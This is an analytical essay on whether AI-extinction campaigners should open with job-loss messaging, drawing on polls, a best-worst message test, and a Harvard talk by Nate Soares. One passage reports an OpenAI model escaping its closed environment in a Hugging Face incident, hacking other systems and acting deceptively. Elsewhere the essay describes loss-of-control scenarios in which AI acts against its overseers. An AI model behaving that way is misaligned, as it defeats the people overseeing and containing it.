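# Job loss as a way into public concern about catastrophic AI risk: does it build trust or divert attention?

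## The proposal and the steps it depends on

Many people worry that advanced artificial intelligence will take their jobs. Some think it could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control over its future. A number of campaigners whose main fear is extinction now propose to start the public conversation with jobs, because almost anyone can imagine being out of work but few can imagine human extinction. Others who share that fear reply that this approach misleads the public and will lead to laws that protect wages without addressing the larger danger.

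Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat chairing a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, accidentally brought together worries about job loss and catastrophic AI risk. He had already said that the displacement of millions of workers was perhaps his biggest nightmare. He then read Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, Altman's own description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes the exchange.

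The line comes from Altman's blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), which describes a machine that is indifferent to people and wipes them out while pursuing some other goal. The post contains nothing about employment. At the hearing, however, Altman answered Blumenthal's question as one about jobs. He said that GPT-4 was a tool that did tasks, not jobs, and that it would automate some jobs away entirely, with better ones to follow. Christina Montgomery of IBM talked about retraining. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, gave his own view on jobs, then said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is". When pressed, Altman said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", but he did not specify the harm.

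People on Twitter mocked the senator. Two years later, the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone recalled the line in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* (2025), though she misdated the hearing to July. She thought the mockery was reasonable, but then asked whether the two threats are as different as they sound.

Both sides of the later argument could cite this exchange as evidence. A warning about extinction got attention in the Senate because it touched on something a senator already feared. But after the discussion turned to jobs, none of the next four answers described how AI might end humanity.

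### Four terms

Job displacement means that workers lose work, or are never hired, because AI does the tasks instead. A publisher displaces two illustrators if it dismisses them because AI now makes its covers. An advertising agency also displaces people if it stops hiring junior copywriters because AI does their work, even though nobody loses a job.

Structural unemployment is lasting unemployment that occurs because employers no longer want the skills people have. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred distinguish it from frictional unemployment, the gap while someone looks for their next job. A translator who spends three months between agencies is frictionally unemployed. If every agency has switched to software and the translator needs years to learn another trade, the unemployment is structural. Sterri and Skjelbred add that AI could make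 structural unemployment worse, because people may not retrain if they expect AI to take the new job before they are ready for it. They call this anticipatory helplessness.

Displacement does not have to end in structural unemployment. Altman predicted in his Senate testimony that AI would displace many workers but cause little structural unemployment. Marcus told the same senators that past recoveries did not guarantee future ones, and that artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs.

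Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the permanent loss of human control. One example, from Altman's post, is an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high mortality rate. He thought such a virus was more likely to appear than a hostile machine intelligence, but unlikely to kill everyone.

Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, as Altman's indifferent machine would. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Many of the scenarios behind such answers involve loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them.

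### How the charge of distraction changed sides

The usual complaint in 2023 was that warnings of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as the disinformation, housing discrimination and impersonation fraud that Blumenthal had listed in his opening remarks.

At that time, most of those giving the warnings were not addressing the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Then some of them turned to the public. ControlAI, a campaign group whose founder Andrea Miotti speaks of a "massive awareness gap with the public", began paying popular video makers, and one science episode it sponsored drew 1.8 million views. Campaigners who reach that many people have to decide what to tell them first.

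Several campaigners propose starting with whatever the audience is already worried about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argued that job loss, cyberattacks and surveillance "may be the gateway that gets x-risk [existential risk] on the table". John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, told the publication that extinction was his primary concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a technology founder similarly argued that campaigners should start with an immediate harm and rely on an engaged public to learn the rest. The founder also cited experiments in which stories about extinction did not reduce people's concern about immediate harms, which somewhat weakens the 2023 complaint that talk of extinction distracts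 from those harms.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement that takes up everyone's grievances will end up dropping existential risk, the one concern it was meant to promote. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, reject the indirect approach in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* They call it dishonest and probably unnecessary, and think it aims at the wrong remedies and uses up time that may be short.

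The two camps are closer than this suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that campaigners can build support by pointing out where the issues overlap, but they object to hiding one's real view behind a milder one. The founder on the forum still wants campaigners to discuss extinction, just not to open with it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people's existing concern about jobs serves as an entry point to concern about extinction or as a substitute for it. It is hard to tell from outside which role it plays, and a campaign can drift from the first to the second without anyone deciding that it should.

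People still make the older complaint that warnings about extinction distract from other risks. In September, Albergotti (2026) warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that if we blindly believe the people who say AI could kill us, we will miss real risks such as economic destabilization. A month later, Alexander was still rebutting the claim that AI companies talk about extinction to divert attention from nearer harms.

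### The chain of steps

For a conversation about jobs to end in a lower risk of catastrophe, a good deal has to go right in between.

1. Job messages win attention, and more of it than a plain warning of extinction would.
2. Concern transfers. Someone who began by worrying about wages comes to worry about extinction as well. Where one worry raises another in this way there is spillover; where it uses up the room for the other there is crowding out.
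3. The link between the dangers is real, so that the speaker is not merely changing the subject.
4. Listeners trust the messenger, and go on trusting after they learn what the messenger fears most.
5. People act: they vote on the issue, write to representatives, join something or strike.
6. Allies stay allied. A union that has won severance pay and retraining may feel that it has what it came for. In the worse case the coalition undergoes capture, and one part of it takes over the aims of the whole.
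7. The resulting laws reduce catastrophic risk. A retraining fund may be excellent policy and still have no effect on what an AI company builds next.

If each step had an 80% chance of holding, and the chances were independent, the whole chain would hold about 21% of the time. Those numbers are invented and the steps are certainly not independent, but a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to hold. A direct warning about extinction also needs attention, trust, action and good laws. The job route further requires that concern about job loss carry over to catastrophic risk and that the two be really linked, and it relies more on allies who joined for another reason.

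Supporters describe the link between job loss and catastrophic risk in different ways. The publication Transformer called loss of control and gradual disempowerment (humanity losing influence step by step as AI replaces people) natural extensions of concentrated power and job displacement. On this view, one danger leads to the other. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that jobs, surveillance and data centres are symptoms of a deeper problem, a set of executives and investors whom nobody holds to account. On his view, the dangers share a cause, and neither has to lead to the other. One Transformer reader objected that loss of control is in no way an extension of job displacement. That objection does not apply to McCoy's version, but his version gives campaigners less to say about why a person worried about their job should fear extinction in particular.

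One version of the proposal relies on concern about jobs alone, which need not lead to concern about catastrophic risk. Sterri and Skjelbred want labour movements to campaign over job losses and win an international ban on frontier AI research, meaning research on the most powerful systems. Workers would demand that governments freeze AI at a level that no longer threatens employment. The freeze would protect against extinction "incidentally", even if the workers had never heard of superintelligence.

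Making the transfer step easier makes the other steps harder. Sterri and Skjelbred think the plan works only if automation arrives as a sudden shock, because workers who lose their jobs gradually tend to blame themselves and governments can placate them with small concessions. In the short run, they argue, this might mean opposing measures that reduce the harm to workers, since "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They grant that this is ethically dubious and might defeat itself if it became known. The argument is now published in a journal, and a union official who read it would have good reason to wonder about the motives of any AI safety campaigner who offered an alliance.

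### A break-even condition

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a message about jobs engages 30% of the people who hear it and a direct message about extinction engages 10%. Out of 1,000 listeners, the direct message would leave 100 people concerned about extinction, while the job message would leave 300 concerned about jobs. The job message would produce more concern about extinction only if more than 100 of those 300 people, over a third, became concerned about extinction too.

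In general, let j be the share that the job message engages, d the share that the direct message engages, and t the share of the job audience that carries its concern across. The job route reaches more people on extinction when

j × t > d, or equivalently t > d / j.

The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. If the direct message engaged 5%, one in six would have to cross; if it engaged 20%, two in three would. The value of d is not fixed by human nature. In September 2026, CNN's *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas 2026) described parents who were asking whether AI could end humanity before their children grew up. They are some evidence against the idea that ordinary people cannot take in extinction, and the more such parents there are, the higher d is and the larger the share that must cross. Real values for j and d are also hard to find. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*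 cites scores from a British trial, 58 out of 100 for job loss and 14 for extinction, but these are points on an index of willingness to act, not shares of an audience, so they cannot go into the formula.

The condition gives everyone equal weight. If people who arrive through concern about jobs do half as much about extinction as people who arrive through concern about extinction, the threshold in the example doubles to two thirds. People also differ in how much influence they have. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares recalls a dinner at which the boldest worry other guests would voice to an elected official was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that the bigger fear was superintelligence wiping everyone out, which could begin within three years. One such official may matter more than several hundred other listeners, and a milder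 message would have been wasted on that official.

It also gives no value, good or bad, to the people who never carry their concern across. Call that value v, where 1 would make such a person as useful against catastrophe as someone who fears extinction. The condition then becomes

j × (t + (1 − t) × v) > d.

With the same 30% and 10%, a v of 0.2 cuts the necessary transfer from a third to a sixth. If v is above a third, no transfer is needed, which is in effect what Sterri and Skjelbred are betting on. But v can be negative if people who care only about jobs pull the coalition towards laws that use up political effort and leave dangerous research alone. At a v of minus 0.2, the necessary transfer rises to 44%. Much of the disagreement between Sherman and Leicht is about whether v is positive or negative.

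The proposal also depends on having enough time. Persuading people about jobs, then about extinction, and only then passing a law takes longer than asking for the law at the start, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that there are years to spare. The objection is stronger against Sterri and Skjelbred, because dangerous systems might exist well before job losses are large enough to cause a revolt. They reply that investors want returns, so companies must sell each generation of AI before they can pay for the next, and mass automation should therefore arrive before the danger does. This holds only as long as the products that replace workers stay less capable than systems that could kill people, and no company uses the income from those products to build such systems in private.

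## What worries people more, and how the answer depends on the question

The break-even condition compares how many people each message engages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the closest attempt to measure this. It tested short messages against each other with 1,063 people in the United States. Messages about jobs came first and those about extinction last.

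Opinion polls give a less clear answer. In spring 2026, more Americans worried about AI replacing human jobs than about AI ending the human race, but the share of workers worried about their own jobs was smaller than the share of Americans worried about extinction. In September, after a series of public warnings, a different pollster asked a broader question and found nearly three quarters of Americans concerned about human survival.

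### The message test

The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions on 20 or 21 October 2025. For each question, the respondent saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling.

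Market researchers call this maximum difference scaling, or best-worst scoring. Fifteen questions with four messages each come to 60 showings per person, so each person saw each message about 3.3 times, and the whole sample saw it about 3,540 times. The simplest way to score a message is to count how often people chose it as best, subtract how often they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of showings. Suppose people chose a message about jobs as best 1,400 times and as worst 500 times. Its score would be

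(1,400 − 500) / 3,540 ≈ 0.25.

If those two counts were reversed for a message about extinction, it would score −0.25. If people chose at random, every message would win a quarter of its showings, lose a quarter and score about zero.

Those counts are only illustrative. In the real test, messages about jobs had the highest average, those about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People tended to choose messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of six. Jobs also came far ahead of extinction in the British trial that the founder on the Effective Altruism Forum cited.

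Best-worst scoring is good at separating messages that people would all call "important" on an ordinary scale. It does this by comparing messages with each other, so the scores don't show how compelling people find each one. Suppose everyone in a sample would rate one extinction message 8.5 out of 10 and every other message between 8.6 and 9. They would pick the extinction message as worst every time it appeared, giving it the lowest possible score, −1, although they found it almost as compelling as the top message. It would also score −1 if everyone rated it 1 out of 10. Because each question requires a best and a worst choice, some messages will be picked as worst even if people would sign a petition about all 18.

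There were also only three messages per theme, so one poor message can lower a theme's average. This happened with mental health, whose average rose to zero without the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". The same could be true of extinction, even though it did badly in nearly every group, because every group saw the same three messages. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the tactic behind the wording, which is some reassurance, but they acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages.

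The test measured the messages' relative appeal, not their persuasiveness. Trippenbach and colleagues did not ask respondents how worried they were before and after, include a comparison group that saw no messages, or count signatures. Their conclusion that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action" therefore goes beyond their data. Someone might choose an extinction message as least compelling because they disbelieve it, have heard it many times, or find it clumsily worded.

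Trippenbach and Scala are campaigners at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to rouse the public over AI. In July 2025, three months before the test, the foundation announced that people were ready to act because they thought AI would worsen almost everything they cared about. Trippenbach and Scala have a stake in the strategy of starting with concerns other than extinction, but they do not wish to belittle extinction. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they want policies that would reduce that danger.

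Even so, a campaigner with only one sentence to say to an average American would do better to talk about jobs than extinction. It is less clear that jobs are a better opening than children. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so a campaigner who chose that theme ran less risk of picking a weak message. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs also rarely connected that concern with politics.

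### Three explanations for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the public's weak response to extinction risk to human psychology: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the subject, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of the three explanations in the case of AI. If they are right, direct warnings will always engage few people. If the problem is instead how campaigners have presented the warning so far, a better warning could engage many more, which would weaken the case for using job loss to raise concern.

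The point about death rests on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety, and that people respond by clinging to their self-esteem and existing worldview. A message such as "everyone dies" would then get people's attention but also lead them to dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from other fields, including cancer care, where people are often reluctant to talk about death, and advertising, where reminders of death made people cling harder to what they already believed. These findings may not apply to warnings about AI, because a campaigner, unlike a doctor with a dying patient, can also tell people how to prevent the deaths.

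The message test also gives reason to doubt that reminders of death make people turn away. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality. Messages about children also did well, and people in the focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers who died by suicide and whose deaths the news linked to chatbots. People may find a stranger's death easier to think about than their own, but that would not explain the result for weapons of mass destruction, since nuclear weapons could kill them too.

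Exponential growth bias is the tendency to guess far too low when something keeps doubling. Trippenbach and colleagues think it stops people from seeing how quickly AI could improve once AI systems help to build their successors. A YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 American citizens, conducted from 31 March to 2 April, fits this rather well. It asked how AI compares with professionals at various tasks now, and how it will compare in ten years. Americans as a whole expected almost no progress in scientific research, creating software or running a business. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better than people and 28% thought it would be in a decade. The figures were 34% and 37% for creating software, and 12% and 14% for running a business.

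But in the same survey 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or at least somewhat likely to become so. Many people seem to accept the general claim without applying it to particular tasks. The bias also doesn't explain why job loss worried people so much more than extinction did. Someone who expects AI to stop improving also has less reason to fear mass unemployment, yet 64% of the sample expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Perhaps job loss worries people more because today's systems can already displace some workers, whereas extinction requires systems that do not yet exist.

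The third explanation is personal reference. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people engage with AI when it touches their own lives. This is the most intuitive explanation and probably the main reason campaigners like the subject of jobs. Yet most of the worry about jobs is about other people's. In YouGov's April survey, 76% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI replacing human jobs, but only 36% of those with a job were concerned that they would lose that job, or some of their hours or pay, to AI. Only 2% of the sample said this had already happened to them, and about 13% could name anyone, themselves included, to whom it had happened.

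Other surveys also suggest that people's concerns about AI extend beyond their own lives. In an October 2025 survey by University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers, 48.6% of American adults saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. The polling firm Blue Rose Research, in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), describes anxiety about AI as having moved from a personal matter to a social one, and reports that 79% of the public worry that the government has no plan for the displacement of whole industries. In the message test, people without children ranked the messages about children second. World Guardians, one of the two audiences that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend to campaigners, worry more than most about what AI will do to future generations but feel fairly safe at work.

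So people can care a good deal about an AI danger that they do not expect to meet. They may need something to picture, and nobody has seen a machine take over the way everyone has seen a closed factory or an empty shop. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely a thing is by how easily an example comes to mind. They also use it, in effect, to explain an awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which was about nuclear war and did move public opinion. They say that people in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities. Few people now have such memories, but when YouGov (2025) asked Americans in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, well ahead of climate change at 34% and a pandemic at 26%. A well-known precedent seems to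 be enough, even without personal experience.

If the lack of a precedent keeps people from worrying about catastrophe, events can supply one. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, offers some evidence for this. In the summer of 2026, Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. By August, details had come out about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings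 with this story. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the danger no longer struck them as far-fetched.

The groups were small, and Engagious changed other things between the rounds. For example, it added an admission to the August script that the subject sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by naming films. Both scripts also began with present-day troubles, including jobs, before turning to catastrophe. Engagious had expected that order to work, but in July it was not enough to make catastrophe plausible, and no group heard about catastrophe first. The rounds are therefore better evidence about the value of a real incident than about the value of starting with jobs.

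### How many people are worried, and about what

Rankings say which message wins. The break-even condition depends on levels, and on levels extinction does better than last place suggests.

In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, the reverse of the order in the message test, where jobs beat children. They also report that around 60% of people in various polls, including Seismic's, were concerned about losing control of AI. On these figures, concern about losing control was about as common as concern about jobs, so its last place in the message test does not mean that people do not care about it.

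The YouGov survey of April 2026 allows a closer comparison, because it asked the same sample about both dangers. On the possibility of AI resulting in "the replacement of human jobs", 45% were very concerned and 31% somewhat concerned. On a similar question about AI ending the human race, 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Job loss worried far more people, and most of the difference was in the share who were very concerned. But 45% were still at least somewhat concerned about extinction, a larger share than the 36% of workers who worried about their own jobs. The same gap appeared in a YouGov survey from late 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, in which 36% were concerned about extinction and 72% were not concerned about losing their own job or hours.

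Job replacement also ranked only eleventh among the 15 possible results of AI in YouGov's survey, by the share of people who were very concerned. It came behind deepfakes at 63%, political propaganda at 56% and the loss of privacy at 54%. "A decline of human oversight in decision-making" came second, at 57%. Some respondents may have been thinking of an automated loan refusal rather than a machine that nobody can switch off, but the phrase is still much closer to loss of control than job replacement is. Campaigners who want an entry point might do better to start with human oversight.

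Polls that ask about extinction itself give widely different results. YouGov has asked Americans the same question since 2023, and in early 2026 it also asked the question about technology in general. The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and its analyst Jain (2026) described the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September. Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another American poll, which used yet another wording.

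| Source and date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 46% |
| MarketingProfs, late 2024 | The same | 36% |
| YouGov, April 2026 | The same | 45% |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 41% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
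| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | See at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Much of the spread comes from how much a respondent has to believe to agree. Calling extinction likely is a strong prediction, but people can be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival if they merely think the chance is worth worrying about. Someone who put it at 5% might reasonably say yes. Threatening survival is also a looser idea than ending the human race.

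Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. AI and nuclear weapons are both technologies, so the question about whether "a technology" will end humanity should have drawn more concern than the question about AI. It drew slightly less, though the difference is within the margin of error. In October 2025, a Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults found that a majority thought AI would one day destroy humanity, while Android Central (2025) reports that 61% of the same sample thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. One can hold both views, since a machine less intelligent than humans could still launch missiles. But it seems more probable that many people have no settled opinion and react to each statement separately.

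Experts' priorities also depend on the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts considered 24 AI risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth when experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth when they rated the severity of risks within their own fields.

Worry is also different from salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think matter. Respondents in Seismic's five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain adds that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Since 27% of voters thought extinction likely, only about 2% both thought so and named AI as a top issue. That is about one in thirteen of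 the people who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Because the percentages are rounded, the two groups may hardly differ.

This is a serious problem for people who want to warn of extinction directly. They may persuade someone that AI will probably kill everyone and still find that the person votes on the price of food. Warning about job loss is not obviously more effective. People rank unemployment above AI as a problem, but a voter who cares about unemployment may not see it as an AI issue, and the 6% in The Argument's poll already includes everyone who put AI first because of jobs.

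### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. That month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of extinction within a decade. *AISN #81* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, recounts both events and describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. Neither warning started with job loss, so the month offers a rough test of whether a direct message about extinction can reach the American public.

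Ideally, one pollster would have asked the same question a week before and a week after the warnings. The closest available evidence is Quinnipiac's question on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. At the end of September, 53% said more harm, about the same as in March. The warnings did not make people noticeably more negative about AI in daily life. But a person could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to this question.

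The evidence that the warnings raised concern about extinction is suggestive but badly timed. Quinnipiac's 73% came after the warnings, but it can't be reliably compared with the 45% that YouGov found in April, because Quinnipiac's looser wording might explain the difference on its own. YouGov's own question is a better guide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026. Unless moderates were far less worried than either group, the national figure must by then have risen above April's 45%. However, the comparison spans more than three years, and liberals could have changed their minds at any point in that period.

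The split fits what Engagious saw in July, when warnings from company heads moved liberals but not conservatives, and it is what one would expect if warnings from insiders drove the rise. But liberals may instead have come to associate AI with technology billionaires and an administration friendly to them, and so think worse of everything about it. The party gap also appears in general questions. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

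Factors other than the warnings may also have raised worry about AI. Worry was already rising before anyone resigned. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey in late June, reports growing concern about AI in general and about job loss in particular. The Hugging Face incident became fully public in the summer, and since most of Engagious' participants had not heard of it in August, many Americans may have learned of it in the same weeks as the warnings. Quinnipiac's introduction mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents and a debate over competition with China. The midterm election campaign was also under way, but American party politics cannot fully explain the rise, because YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes rising worry in Britain in the week of the warnings. Our World in Data points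 out that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare, and without them nobody can tell how much each cause contributed.

Concern about extinction has risen and fallen before. It stood at 46% in 2023, a year of prominent warnings, fell to 36% by late 2024, and was back to 45% in April 2026, before Coxon resigned. Trippenbach and colleagues had reason to write in November 2025 that three years of warnings had produced no mass movement and no strong sign of growing fear. The recovery since then counts against their stronger claim, that most people cannot engage with the subject at all. But the earlier fall suggests that the attention a dramatic warning attracts can fade within two years.

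People also came away from the news more worried about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone in the larger group may want tighter rules on users and criminals but see little need to stop companies from building systems that nobody can control. A direct warning about extinction can therefore also fail to build support for preventing uncontrollable AI, though it is more closely related to that risk than a warning about wages.

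### An evening at Harvard

National polls survey different people each time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the same people twice in one evening. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes at Harvard University, arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent 35 minutes asking him to explain the argument and raising objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed a survey both before and after the event.

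Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the shift, because respondents chose from seven bands and the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of another. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

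Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more from the objections, such as the argument that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

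Terror management theory would predict that some newcomers would recoil from an hour about everyone dying, but none of the 15 did so in their answers. However, the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who avoid thinking about death had presumably stayed home. Before Soares spoke, 93% of attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, who co-wrote the study, and nobody checked whether they still held their new views a month later.

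The Harvard result and the message test are compatible. One sentence about extinction does worse than one about jobs, but an hour of argument can change the minds of people who are willing to listen. Much of the case for starting with jobs is that it might persuade more people to listen for that long. Nobody at Harvard had come to hear about unemployment, so the nine newcomers who changed their minds don't show how an audience drawn by that topic would have responded to the rest of the talk.

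## Whether the two worries compete or reinforce each other

People who fear losing their jobs to AI might become more worried about extinction too, or they might have less room for that worry. Psychologists have a theory for each outcome. Under the finite pool of worry hypothesis, people have a limited emotional capacity for worry, so a growing fear of one thing pushes out the fear of another. Under the affect generalisation hypothesis, worry spreads, so someone alarmed about one danger becomes more easily alarmed about the next. The evidence so far is mixed, according to *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*.

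The two worries can also compete for space on a newspaper's front page, a Senate committee's time, and a foundation's annual grant budget, all of which are limited. Job loss could crowd out extinction in all three places even if every individual became more worried about both.

### What a test has to measure

A campaigner who opens with jobs needs to know how much the opening changes concern about catastrophe. Call the change Δ:

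Δ = concern about catastrophe among people who received the job message − concern among similar people who did not.

A positive Δ means spillover, and a negative Δ means crowding out. Assigning people at random is the surest way to make the two groups similar. The break-even condition used t, the share of the job audience whose worry about jobs leads them to worry about extinction too. Without a comparison group, it is easy to overestimate t by counting people who would have feared extinction anyway.

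An ordinary poll cannot measure Δ, even if it finds that the two worries go together, because a general distrust of technology may be producing both, and a message about jobs may not change that distrust. Suppose that 40 people out of 100 worry about their jobs, and that 24 of those 40 also fear catastrophe, compared with 12 of the other 60. If job worry caused the difference, a campaign that made 20 more people worry about jobs would raise their rate of fearing catastrophe from 20% to 60%, adding eight people, but the poll cannot show that it did.

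Suppose the campaigner gets 20 more people to worry about jobs, four of whom already feared catastrophe. Then eight of the people who have both fears stop worrying about catastrophe, because job loss now seems more urgent.

| | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about jobs | 40 people, of whom 24 fear catastrophe (60%) | 60 people, of whom 20 fear catastrophe (33%) |
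| Not worried about jobs | 60 people, of whom 12 fear catastrophe (20%) | 40 people, of whom 8 fear catastrophe (20%) |
| Everyone who fears catastrophe | 36 | 28 |

The campaigner has lost eight people because of the message. In a second poll, people who worry about jobs would still be more likely than others to fear catastrophe.

*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, a questionnaire study, reports a correlation of this kind. The 65 participants who strongly agreed that AI might soon replace their job averaged 9.35 on existential anxiety, against 5.85 for the 26 who strongly disagreed. Most of the gap comes from those 26, since every other group averaged between 8.44 and 9.39. AI may not frighten these 26 people at all. The scores don't show how their anxiety would change if a campaigner convinced them that their jobs were at risk.

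People who worry about their own jobs do not always worry about everyone else. *What is Work For?* (2026) groups 6,224 survey respondents by what they want from work. Those who work mainly for status were very concerned about their own jobs but less concerned about what AI would do to the economy, politics and the country. The most anxious about society were those who work mainly for the pay. The survey's index of threats to society did not include catastrophe, but the result should still concern campaigners, because some of the people who respond most readily to "AI will take your job" may have little interest in what it will do to others.

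An average can also hide opposite reactions. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) identifies four groups of American adults who differ in both which AI risks worry them and how much they worry. If a job message raised fear of catastrophe by ten points in half an audience and lowered it by ten points in the other half, Δ would be zero, but a campaigner who could tell the halves apart would want to treat them differently.

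### Headlines about extinction

In the largest experiments on competing AI worries, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about extinction makes people worry less about present harms, rather than the reverse. They recruited 10,800 people in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

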